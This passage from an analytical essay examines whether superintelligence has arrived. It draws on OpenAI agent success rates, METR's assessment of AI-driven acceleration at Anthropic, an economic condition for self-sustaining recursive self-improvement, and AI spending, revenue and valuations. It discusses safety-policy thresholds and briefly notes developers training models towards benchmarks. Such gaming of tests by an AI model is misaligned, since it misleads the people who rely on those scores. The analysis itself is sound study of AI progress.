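A full tenfold difference would shrink Naam's gaps from 33 and 41 to about three and four. But ten is the upper end of the estimates, and OpenAI's time estimates may not assume an expert. OpenAI's estimates could also be too long, in which case the real gaps would be larger than Naam says.

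A gap of 33 times is five doublings, so at one doubling every 3.6 months, agents in real use would reach the same length about 18 months later. After the full correction for experts, the delay would be about six months. Naam himself makes a similar point, that exponential growth soon makes up for even a hundredfold difference. His argument against a fast takeoff therefore depends on the slow growth as well as the low level. The expert correction can't explain the slow growth, because a constant factor doesn't change the doubling time.

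A change in the requests could explain it. OpenAI found that its researchers increasingly delegated longer and higher-level tasks. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. If researchers gave agents the easy three-hour tasks in March and the hard ones in October, the agents could have improved much more than their success rate did.

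But the mix of work also changed in the agents' favour. Monitoring and technical help, which agents are especially good at, were among the kinds of agent work that grew most at OpenAI between January and August. If a length band had contained only serving code in March, its success rate would have been 25%. If monitoring, with a success rate of 79%, had then grown to 39% of the band by October, the band's success rate would have risen to 46% without any improvement in the agents. A shift that large is unlikely, but OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise.

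Nobody can tell from the totals which of these effects was stronger. OpenAI could find out by keeping a random sample of March's requests, with the code and data as they were then, and giving the same sample to each new agent. It could also give some requests to human engineers to learn how many were impossible and how long the others take. Until a company does this, the share of impossible requests is a guess that has a large effect on forecasts. If the trends in the table continued, the 80% horizon would reach a 40-hour working week in about 11 years if no requests were impossible, in five years if 10% were, and in three years if 20% were.

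### What the records say about superintelligence

The 46% success rate on requests that would take a person two to four hours is strong evidence against Musk's claim that superintelligence has arrived. If OpenAI's researchers had been using a superintelligent system in October, it should have finished nearly every request that was possible, so more than half of these requests would have to have been impossible. A company could be hiding a far better system from its own researchers, but it would then be giving up the work the system could do for them.

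Wang's claim that superintelligence is on its way depends more on growth, and the evidence on growth is mixed. The rates at which agents finish real tasks alone at least roughly doubled in seven months, so progress is not confined to benchmarks. But the forecasts that Naam criticises depend on agents reliable enough to work for weeks without supervision. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a chain of 20 steps only 36% of the time if nobody catches its mistakes. OpenAI's researchers can work around this by checking each step, as long as they have time.

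## Measurements of AI speeding up its own development

If AI agents speed up AI research enough, their present failures will soon matter little. An agent that finishes 46% of a researcher's tasks today may help build one that finishes nearly all of them next year. On METR's newest trend, the time horizon grows tenfold in a year. If AI doubled the pace of progress, the horizon would grow a hundredfold in that time. Proponents therefore care more about whether AI systems are improving at a faster rate than about how good they are now. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham gave much the same reason for studying the question in a July note published by METR (2026). Capabilities had grown quickly for five years, and they wanted to know whether to expect that growth to accelerate.

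AI could speed up its own development long before it can do the research alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" only for a system that can design and develop its own successor without people, and says, "We are not there yet." But researchers who use AI as an assistant may already be working much faster.

### The loop and its condition

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help researchers find better algorithms. The paper measures algorithms by their efficiency, which doubles when a new method needs half as much computing power to train a model to the same standard.

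I. J. Good thought that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and his co-authors disagree, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Each round produces a better model, which speeds up research, but it also leaves harder problems for the next round. The loop sustains itself only if the speedup outweighs the added difficulty.

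Suppose each round makes the next one 10% harder. If the better model makes research 12% faster, the rounds get shorter, and one that took a month at first takes three weeks after 20 rounds. If it makes research only 6% faster, the rounds get longer, and after 20 of them each takes two months. AI speeds up research in both cases, but only in the first does progress accelerate without more staff or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and write the condition for it as

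*r* × *u* × *c* > 1

Here *c* is the percentage gain in a model's capability from 1% more efficiency, and *u* is the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more capability. The return to research, *r*, is how fast efficiency grows for each percentage point of growth in research effort, when progress is steady. *r* is low when ideas quickly become harder to find.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company meets the condition. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, and can start to feed on itself before anyone sees an acceleration. In the example with 12%, rounds are only 9% shorter after the first five, which ordinary variation could easily hide. Companies also learn from each other, so in that model the industry can meet the condition even if no single company does.

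A self-sustaining loop of AI improvement can still stop, because AI may be good at improving some parts of model training and bad at others, and some parts have little room for improvement. For example, if kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip, already use half of the chip's capacity, their efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts". They also distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. An AI could rapidly get better at speeding up training code while hardly improving at the work most businesses pay for, as Hanson expects.

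### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed attempt to measure the acceleration is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, the German version of their text on uncutnews.ch. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and of the computing power used for training, headcounts, staff surveys and spending on agents. They also held about 15 interviews with key employees, with some topics off limits, according to Mowshowitz. METR takes donations and no payment from the companies it evaluates. However, the companies give it access to their models and free usage, which METR also uses for its own research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown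 calls*.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is Anthropic's index, the AECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before then.

Accounts of the report give different ranges of uncertainty because METR gave two. The 95% confidence interval for the AECI figure is 1.5 to 2.8. For the overall pace, METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true value were closer to 1.3 or 3. This second range is a judgment about all the evidence, including doubts about the index itself, though some summaries present it as a confidence interval. Most of the investigators, but not all, came to believe the figure of about 2.

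Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. It estimated an acceleration of 1.5 or more in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, according to Mowshowitz, and 1.7 in the one for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate. The case for an acceleration therefore depends heavily on a few models that outsiders can't test.

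METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. It also saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. It was much less sure of this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail.

### How much of the doubling is due to AI

A company can speed up for reasons other than AI. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration was due to AI. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

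If the AECI rises 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra over the old rate is 0.9. AI's share of that extra is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one. Here is the same sum for METR's other figures:

| Total acceleration | What the figure is | Acceleration from AI alone, if AI caused 80% of the extra |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | METR's low case | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | Lower end of the AECI interval | 1.4 |
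| 1.9 | Best estimate from the AECI | 1.7 |
| 2 | METR's overall judgment | 1.8 |
| 2.8 | Upper end of the AECI interval | 2.4 |
| 3 | METR's high case | 2.6 |

This calculation adds the causes' effects. If the effects multiply instead, AI's part of 1.9 is 1.9^0.8, which is still about 1.7.

The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to what its models can do. The threshold is called "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and Naam describes it as the point where AI doubles the company's pace of progress. A few days before METR's report came out, Anthropic disclosed in its stock-market listing papers that it "may imminently meet" this definition, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*.

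An estimate of 1.7 fits "imminently", but METR's Ajeya Cotra read both the report and the policy and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. For AI alone to have doubled the pace, the total acceleration would have to be at least 2.25, which is well inside the interval for the AECI. The acceleration may also have been higher at the end of the year than the year's average. If it rose steadily from 1.5 to 2.3, the average would be 1.9, but by the end AI would be responsible for 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 of the extra, slightly more than a doubling. METR gave recent increases in some growth rates as one reason its estimate might be too low.

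Cotra could be right, but the published numbers aren't enough to show it. The estimate of AI's contribution is an uncertain total multiplied by a guess about how much of it AI caused, so it isn't precise enough to distinguish 1.7 from 2.

### Why METR discounted the staff polls

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls. Users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because a gain in individual productivity isn't the same as a gain in the company's productivity.

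METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's surveys in a May review of the company's February risk report, objecting to a small sample, coarse questions and the way the questions were framed. Such questions are also hard to answer well. A programmer who has an agent write a tool in ten minutes may count the two days she would have needed to write it by hand as time saved, even if she would never have thought the tool worth two days of work. In its own survey, METR (2026) measured speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but put the increase in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times.

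Counting lines of code has a similar weakness. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, calculated that coding agents alone must have made the company's researchers more than twice as productive. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his method.

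Even an accurate figure for each researcher would overstate the gain for the company, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Suppose researchers' output and computing power matter equally, so that with the same computing power, the speed of research rises with the square root of researchers' output. A true 12-fold gain in output would then make research about 3.5 times as fast, and doubling the speed of research would take a fourfold gain in output. Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in the spring. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called this very unlikely if taken strictly to mean that AI is worth as much as having every technical employee work four times as many hours.

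### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR could publish its conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. It added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible readings, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them.

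Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would give competitors a roadmap for going faster, which would add to the risks that worry METR. He promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its policy.

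Naam called the secrecy irresponsible for a company that expects to reach such a threshold soon, and pointed out that OpenAI had published much more detailed records of its agents' work. Mowshowitz also wanted fewer cuts and suggested that Congress demand the full report, but he thinks the unpublished evidence supports a stronger case than the published part. METR's wording suggests that the investigators learned more than they could publish, but METR also said that several readings were plausible, so it is doubtful that the rest of the evidence was conclusive.

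Mowshowitz's better argument is that the investigators changed their minds after seeing the data, which makes their conclusion more convincing than if they had expected it. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. However, Anthropic chose which data METR saw and was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

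### Other explanations for the doubling

Anthropic may partly have been catching up. Naam argues that it started behind its rivals, and that a company in that position can adopt methods others have already shown to work. METR also listed an unusually slow start as a reason its figure might be too high. As an invented example, suppose Anthropic gained 10 points a year on the index before October 2025 while the leading companies gained 14. Growing 1.9 times as fast would bring it to 19 points a year, only about 1.4 times the leaders' old rate. But catching up can't explain progress after a company has reached the front, so this explanation will weaken if Anthropic keeps up its new pace.

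The public figures for other developers don't show a doubling either. OpenAI's internal index has recently risen by 16.4 points a year, only slightly more than the 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. If AI were doubling the pace of research everywhere, OpenAI's figure should be higher, unless its agents help it much less than Claude helps Anthropic. Epoch AI's index excludes unreleased models, so any recent acceleration would appear there only after a delay.

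By Naam's account, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, and left open how much came from AI. They also found that each further unit of progress costs more than the last. Seb Krier of Google DeepMind raised a related objection, that Anthropic's spending on computing power seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

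METR's finding that growth in training compute did not speed up answers only part of this, because a company can also spend more on experiments, staff and running agents. Spending on agents fits both explanations, since the money pays for work done by AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If Anthropic did something similar, METR could be right that AI caused most of the acceleration, and Garicano and Imas could also be right that higher spending explains much of it. The acceleration would then not be self-sustaining, because it would depend on spending continuing to grow.

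The finding about training compute also makes METR's result more surprising. Cunningham and colleagues report that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, while efficiency has roughly tripled each year. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for nearly 60% of past progress. If compute kept growing at the same rate and total progress still became 1.9 times as fast, efficiency progress would have to become about three times as fast, which means improving about thirtyfold a year. Those are industry figures and Anthropic's may differ, but a change of that size raises the question of whether the index still measures the same thing.

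In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson mentions several ways in which it might not. The benchmarks may behave oddly as scores approach their maximum. Developers may have trained their models towards the tests. They may also have moved computing power from the first stage of training to reinforcement learning, which raises scores on tasks a program can mark, but a company can't move the same computing power twice. However, METR had seen signs that the AECI sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

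A one-time jump and a lasting acceleration look the same for the first year. If a company used to gain 10 points a year and then gains 19, the extra nine could be a one-time jump or part of a new annual rate. A second year would show which, since the company would gain about 10 points after a one-time jump and 19 at the new rate.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

In September, before METR's report, Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the values in their condition. In the data they used, efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. They inferred that each tripling of efficiency makes further progress about three times as hard, so *r* is about 1. A tripling of efficiency also adds about seven points to a model's score on Epoch AI's index. To sustain the loop, those seven points must make research three times as productive, or about 15% more productive per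 point. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the economists estimated a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, seven points make research less than twice as productive, so the loop would fade without outside help.

The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. One estimate they list has efficiency growing tenfold a year. That would lower the requirement to about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. But a tenfold gain in efficiency, together with the growth in training compute, should have raised the index by about 25 points a year, far more than the 14 that Epoch AI measured. A threefold gain implies about 17, which is closer. If the recent boom in agents means research effort has more than tripled each year, however, *r* is lower and the requirement is above 15%. The 9% figure also comes from the kind of self-report that METR distrusts.

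The paper describes the whole calculation as very rough. It also suggests that the gain per point has been rising, so it doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of its nine authors, Cunningham and Whitfill, work at METR. The paper is compatible with METR's November report, because a company can double its pace with AI's help while its staff, computing power and budget all grow, and still fall short of the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. In September, Naam estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, a much larger gap than the paper's factor of 1.7 (9% versus 15%).

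The computer scientist Narayanan doubts that faster work inside a company will lead to a sudden change. He points to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They release software somewhat faster, but it is unclear how much their users have gained, and the teams still employ engineers. He expects AI to take over tasks that people understand well enough to specify, while people keep the essential but hard-to-define work between those tasks. That work would limit the speed of the whole process.

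Noahpinion quotes an opposing argument from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that models suddenly became good at, because much of it involves finding many fairly accessible improvements by being very persistent. That may well be true of making training code run faster, where a program can measure the result within minutes. The argument is less convincing for a new model design, which researchers may have to train at great expense before they know whether it works. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help least with that kind of improvement.

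People were still essential to AI development at Anthropic in October. METR heard that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. McCandlish, who agrees with many of METR's conclusions, wrote that METR did not think AI could yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This is hard to reconcile with Musk's claim that superintelligence has arrived, since designing better AI is cognitive work and Anthropic has a strong incentive to use its best system for it. METR's report is among the best evidence available for Wang's claim that superintelligence is on its way, even if the true acceleration is closer to 1.3 times than 2. A company that improves its models 1.3 times as fast makes what used to be four years of progress in about three.

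In Epoch AI's GATE model and an extended version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, the income that better AI earns from customers can pay for more computing power. An acceleration can then continue even if the research loop is too weak to sustain itself, as long as customers pay enough. So far, most of the money that AI companies spend has come from investors.

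## Investment: spending, revenue and market prices

Investors can have good reasons to invest in AI without expecting superintelligence. They can also expect it and still lose money, for instance if competition keeps every AI company from making a profit. Three questions are therefore separate: whether the spending makes sense, whether the people behind it expect superintelligence, and whether share and bond prices reflect that expectation. In public debate, people often treat financial figures as proof of how capable AI is, with critics citing weak revenue and enthusiasts citing a trillion-dollar valuation.

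### What the largest companies spend

The four largest operators of data centres are Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Their capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, was over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That was 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which puts their planned capital expenditure for the whole year at $720–740 billion.

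Until recently, these companies could easily pay for this spending with cash from their ordinary business. In the first nine months of 2025, their operations brought in $144 billion more than they spent on capital. In the same months of 2026, the surplus was only $1.3 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Alphabet and Meta spent over $66 billion buying back their own shares in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026. The table also shows each company's free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure), taken from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

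| Company | Spent, January–September 2026 | Planned for all of 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $175.7 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $132 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | about $106 billion | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $83.1 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Fitzgerald's total for the nine months is about $18 billion higher than the one in the table, probably because he counts some leased equipment.

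Bank of America expects the spending to reach as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, which would exceed the companies' cash from operations by about $163 billion. The companies and Oracle have already issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Musk's SpaceX, which listed its shares in June, plans to invest $88 billion this year and $278 billion next year.

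Shareholders are uneasy about this. After the third-quarter results, the four companies lost nearly $900 billion in combined market value. Alphabet's shares fell the most, partly because its managers admitted that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot don't yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links.

### What customers pay

The best revenue figures come from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November. American rules require an independent audit of the annual accounts in such a filing. Quarterly figures are usually unaudited, but investors can sue if they are misleading.

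Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added the third quarter of 2026. Revenue in that quarter was $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. First-quarter revenue works out to about $4.7 billion.

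The filing also shows a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months. This is a poor measure of how the business performed, because about $94 billion of it arose from notes that convert into Anthropic's shares and became more valuable as the company did. The operating loss for the same period was $1.26 billion. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs far more than capacity under long contracts, and to $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme.

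OpenAI is still private, so its figures depend more on leaks. Its revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to a single unnamed source cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) relayed a report of a $10.9 billion operating loss. If both numbers are right, revenue covered slightly less than half of OpenAI's operating costs.

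Run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year, deserve more suspicion. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. In November, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said on the record that it had been close to $50 billion at the end of September. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* cited unnamed sources who said it was still $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook, and blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2.

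### Has revenue stopped growing?

Robin Hanson wrote in November that AI companies' revenue from customers had plateaued, far below the level that could justify their spending. Revenue had not plateaued by September. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $18 billion in the second quarter and $27 billion in the third. These totals are rough because the two companies calculate revenue differently, but they show growth of nearly 50% in a quarter, which would be almost fivefold over a year if it continued.

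Anthropic's revenue growth slowed, however, from more than 140% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the increase in dollars shrank from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. In the spring, Benjamin Todd had calculated that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. His *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* asked whether the industry would keep up Anthropic's pace or fall back once Anthropic had less market share left to take. By the third quarter, Anthropic's growth had slowed to about the leading companies' 2025 rate.

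The evidence for a plateau is therefore two flat months at OpenAI, after a model that many customers disliked. The plateau may not show up in the next quarterly figures, because a steady run rate of $50 billion means $12.5 billion a quarter, 25% more than OpenAI took in over the summer, when sales were still climbing. Anthropic's autumn figures will be more informative about the industry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, guessed that Anthropic's growth would pick up again.

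### Whether the spending can pay for itself

The other half of Hanson's claim, that revenue is far too low for the spending, requires a calculation. Suppose the four companies spend $725 billion in one year, that what they buy lasts five years, and that they want a return of 10% a year. Like a borrower repaying a loan in equal instalments, they then need an annual gross profit of

$725 billion × 0.1 ÷ (1 − 1.1⁻⁵) = $191 billion

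Gross profit is what remains of revenue after the direct costs of running the service, such as electricity. If gross profit is 60% of revenue, the companies need about $319 billion of revenue a year for five years to cover a single year's spending. If they spent as much every year, they would eventually be paying for five years' worth of equipment at once, and would need almost $1.6 trillion of revenue a year.

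At the third quarter's pace, OpenAI and Anthropic together have revenue of about $108 billion a year, about a third of $319 billion. Only part of that revenue goes to data-centre owners. Anthropic spent 57% of its revenue on computing power and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026.

But this comparison is too harsh, because much of the new capacity also serves ordinary cloud customers and the advertising businesses of Google and Meta. Amazon's cloud division took in $46 billion in the third quarter, 39% more than a year before. If half of the $725 billion serves these other uses, AI has to bring in about $160 billion a year to pay for the other half. Outsiders don't know the actual share, and the cloud figures are hard to interpret because AI companies are also cloud customers. When Anthropic pays Amazon for computing power, the same money counts as revenue at both companies.

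Whether the spending is sensible therefore depends mostly on revenue growth. If revenue grew fivefold in a year, it would soon reach any of these targets, but the owners would face heavy losses if it stayed at its November 2026 level.

### The case for a bubble

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, argued on X in November 2025 that large technology companies' accounts make their spending on chips look better than it is. Companies spread the cost of a chip over its expected useful life, recording part of it each year as depreciation. Burry said they were assuming lives that were too long, even though Nvidia brings out new chips every two or three years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

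Suppose a company buys $60 billion of chips. Depreciation is $10 billion a year if the chips are assumed to last six years and $20 billion if they are assumed to last three. The longer assumption therefore raises reported profit by $10 billion in each of the first three years and lowers it by the same amount in each of the next three, without changing cash flow. The greater harm comes if the chips actually wear out or become obsolete early, because the investment must then be recovered sooner. With a three-year life, the payback example requires revenue of $486 billion a year instead of $319 billion. However, some of the money buys buildings and power lines, which last much longer than five years.

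The rental market for chips offers some evidence against Burry. Normally the price of computing power falls by about 30% a year as better chips arrive. Todd reported in the spring that it had risen by 30% in four months, and he put the price of an H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, at about $2 an hour. An owner who can charge more for a chip of that age has no reason to write it off. But this argument depends on computing power staying scarce. If demand weakened, customers would give up the oldest and least efficient chips first.

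Critics also point to circular deals, in which a supplier invests in its own customer. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reported that Nvidia would buy $10 billion of Anthropic's stock, and Anthropic runs its models partly on Nvidia's chips. Amazon and Alphabet own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. If a customer spends a supplier's $10 billion investment on that supplier's chips, the supplier reports $10 billion of sales, though no one outside the two companies has paid for anything.

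So far, Anthropic depends little on these circular deals. Its customers paid it $33.2 billion in nine months, well over the $18.8 billion it spent on computing power and infrastructure. But it has also signed contracts worth $895 billion, almost all for computing, and about $448 billion of that falls due before the end of 2030. OpenAI has committed to spending around $750 billion by the end of the decade. The circular deals would make a downturn worse, because if an AI company's revenue fell short, its suppliers would lose both a customer and part of the value of their shares in it.

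*The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?* is a written discussion between Burry, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others, held when Claude Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's newest model. Burry said that people had mainly used ChatGPT for search, cheating at school and coding, yet it had set off trillions in spending. He also doubted that stock analysts understood how much software companies would have to keep spending just to maintain their new equipment. Clark was more hopeful, and said Anthropic often tells policymakers that today's AI is the worst it will ever be. He granted that studies of productivity conflict, but said that developers would hardly be adopting coding tools so enthusiastically if the tools slowed them down.

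Anthropic's revenue since then suggests that Clark was right about demand, and that coding alone was a bigger market than Burry's list implied. It doesn't resolve Burry's point about maintenance. Another participant, Dwarkesh Patel, noted that no AI company had kept a lead for long. If that continues, customers may get most of the benefit through low prices, and even very capable AI could be a poor investment.

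### A small chance of an enormous payoff

None of this shows that the people spending the money expect superintelligence. With invented numbers, suppose that $100 invested in AI brings back $90 in today's money if AI stays an ordinary technology, and $500 if it leads to superintelligence. At a probability *p* of superintelligence, the expected return is

$90 × (1 − *p*) + $500 × *p*

The expected return exceeds $100 once *p*, the probability of superintelligence, is above 2.4%, so an investor who thinks superintelligence has a 3% chance would make the same decision as one who thinks it has a 60% chance. If the ordinary business brings back $105, even someone who considers superintelligence impossible should invest.

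The amount companies spend is weak evidence of what their executives believe about superintelligence. An executive who firmly believes in it would presumably want to invest more than one who doubts it, but the supply of chips, electricity and loans limits spending, and outsiders cannot see how much the companies would have spent without those limits. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft recently cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Executives may also invest mainly because they fear a rival will.

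Share prices are more informative, at least about whether investors confidently expect superintelligence. Anthropic sold shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Suppose it would be worth $1 trillion as an ordinary software company and $50 trillion if it built superintelligence and kept much of the profit. That valuation then implies about a 1% chance that it will do both. If the ordinary company is worth only $500 billion, the implied chance is 2%. These values are guesses, but a buyer who put the chance at 50% should have valued the company at more than $25 trillion.

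The Riemann proof is a rough test of how investors see such results. Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50 on 19 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and Alpöge announced the proof the next day. Two weeks later, after a sharp fall and recovery, the shares were 45% above the issue price of $83, or about 8% above that first trade. Perhaps investors had already expected such a result, or other news had a larger effect on the price. But they didn't treat the proof as a sign that Anthropic would soon own most of the economy. Investors seem to have reacted more to news about sales. On 4 December, reports of OpenAI's stalled revenue contributed to a one-day fall of 5.2% in South Korea's main share index, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*.

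The price of computing power is one test of the claim that superintelligence already exists. Todd expects this price to rise towards the value of the work an extra AI worker can do. He estimates that one H100 chip can run about ten workers at the level of GPT-5. If each could fully replace an office worker paid $50 an hour, customers short of such workers should bid the chip's rent far above $2 an hour. A system much better than the best humans should push the rent higher still, unless it needs vastly more computing power per worker or its owner has kept it from customers. A 30% rise in rent is consistent with demand for useful AI tools and a shortage of chips.

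### Selling advertisements and shares

Some critics judge the companies by what they do. They ask why OpenAI would sell advertisements if it thought it would soon have superintelligence, and why Anthropic's leaders would sell any of their shares now if they thought the shares would soon be worth many times more.

OpenAI's advertising business, which began this year, has reached a run rate of $3 billion, about 6% of the company's total. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, 8.5% of its weekly users, and advertisements bring in some revenue from the rest. A company that expects to build a superintelligent system in a few years has huge computing bills to pay until then, and advertising is an obvious way to help pay them. Advertising would make less sense for a company that already had such a system, because it could surely find more profitable uses for it.

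Anthropic's sale is a harder case, because it didn't urgently need the money. At the end of September it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, while Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* put its computing commitments for the next 12 months at $70 billion. It also sold at an awkward time, a few weeks after some investors had cut their valuation of the company from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

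Even so, a company that believes in superintelligence can have good reason to sell shares, and the more it believes it is in a race to build superintelligence, the stronger that reason is. Anthropic received about $79 billion for roughly 5.3% of the company. Its existing owners gain if the money raises the value of the whole company by more than about 5.6%. If nearly all of that value depends on building superintelligence before its rivals, and the chance of doing so is 30%, the money only has to raise that chance to 31.7%.

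The co-founders also sold nearly $2 billion of their own shares, and that money didn't go to Anthropic. Someone with almost their entire fortune in one company has good reason to sell a little, whatever they expect of its future. Selling most of their holdings would have revealed more about their expectations.

A company's prospectus is better evidence than its chief executive's remarks on a podcast, because shareholders can sue over it. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus and found that the company's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. He also noted that the prospectus mentions the danger to human survival only briefly. Recursive self-improvement is hard to dismiss as a slogan when the company presents it to investors as its strategy. But the prospectus doesn't forecast that the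 strategy will work, since strategies can fail and lawyers encourage companies to list everything that might go wrong.

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would not give in to business pressure. Hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments make that promise expensive to keep. Delaying a profitable model at great cost to shareholders would be much stronger evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe than the share sale was.

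### What interest rates would show

AI companies' shares are an awkward measure because their owners may not capture the gains from AI and a catastrophe would wipe out the shares' value. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed using real interest rates (rates after inflation) instead. They developed the idea in the paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*.

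People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and may want to borrow against their future wealth. People who expect to be dead in ten years have little reason to save either. In both cases fewer people lend and more want to borrow, so the real interest rate should rise. That makes it an unusual test, because it works whether investors expect superintelligence to go very well or very badly. A standard equation in economics puts it roughly like this:

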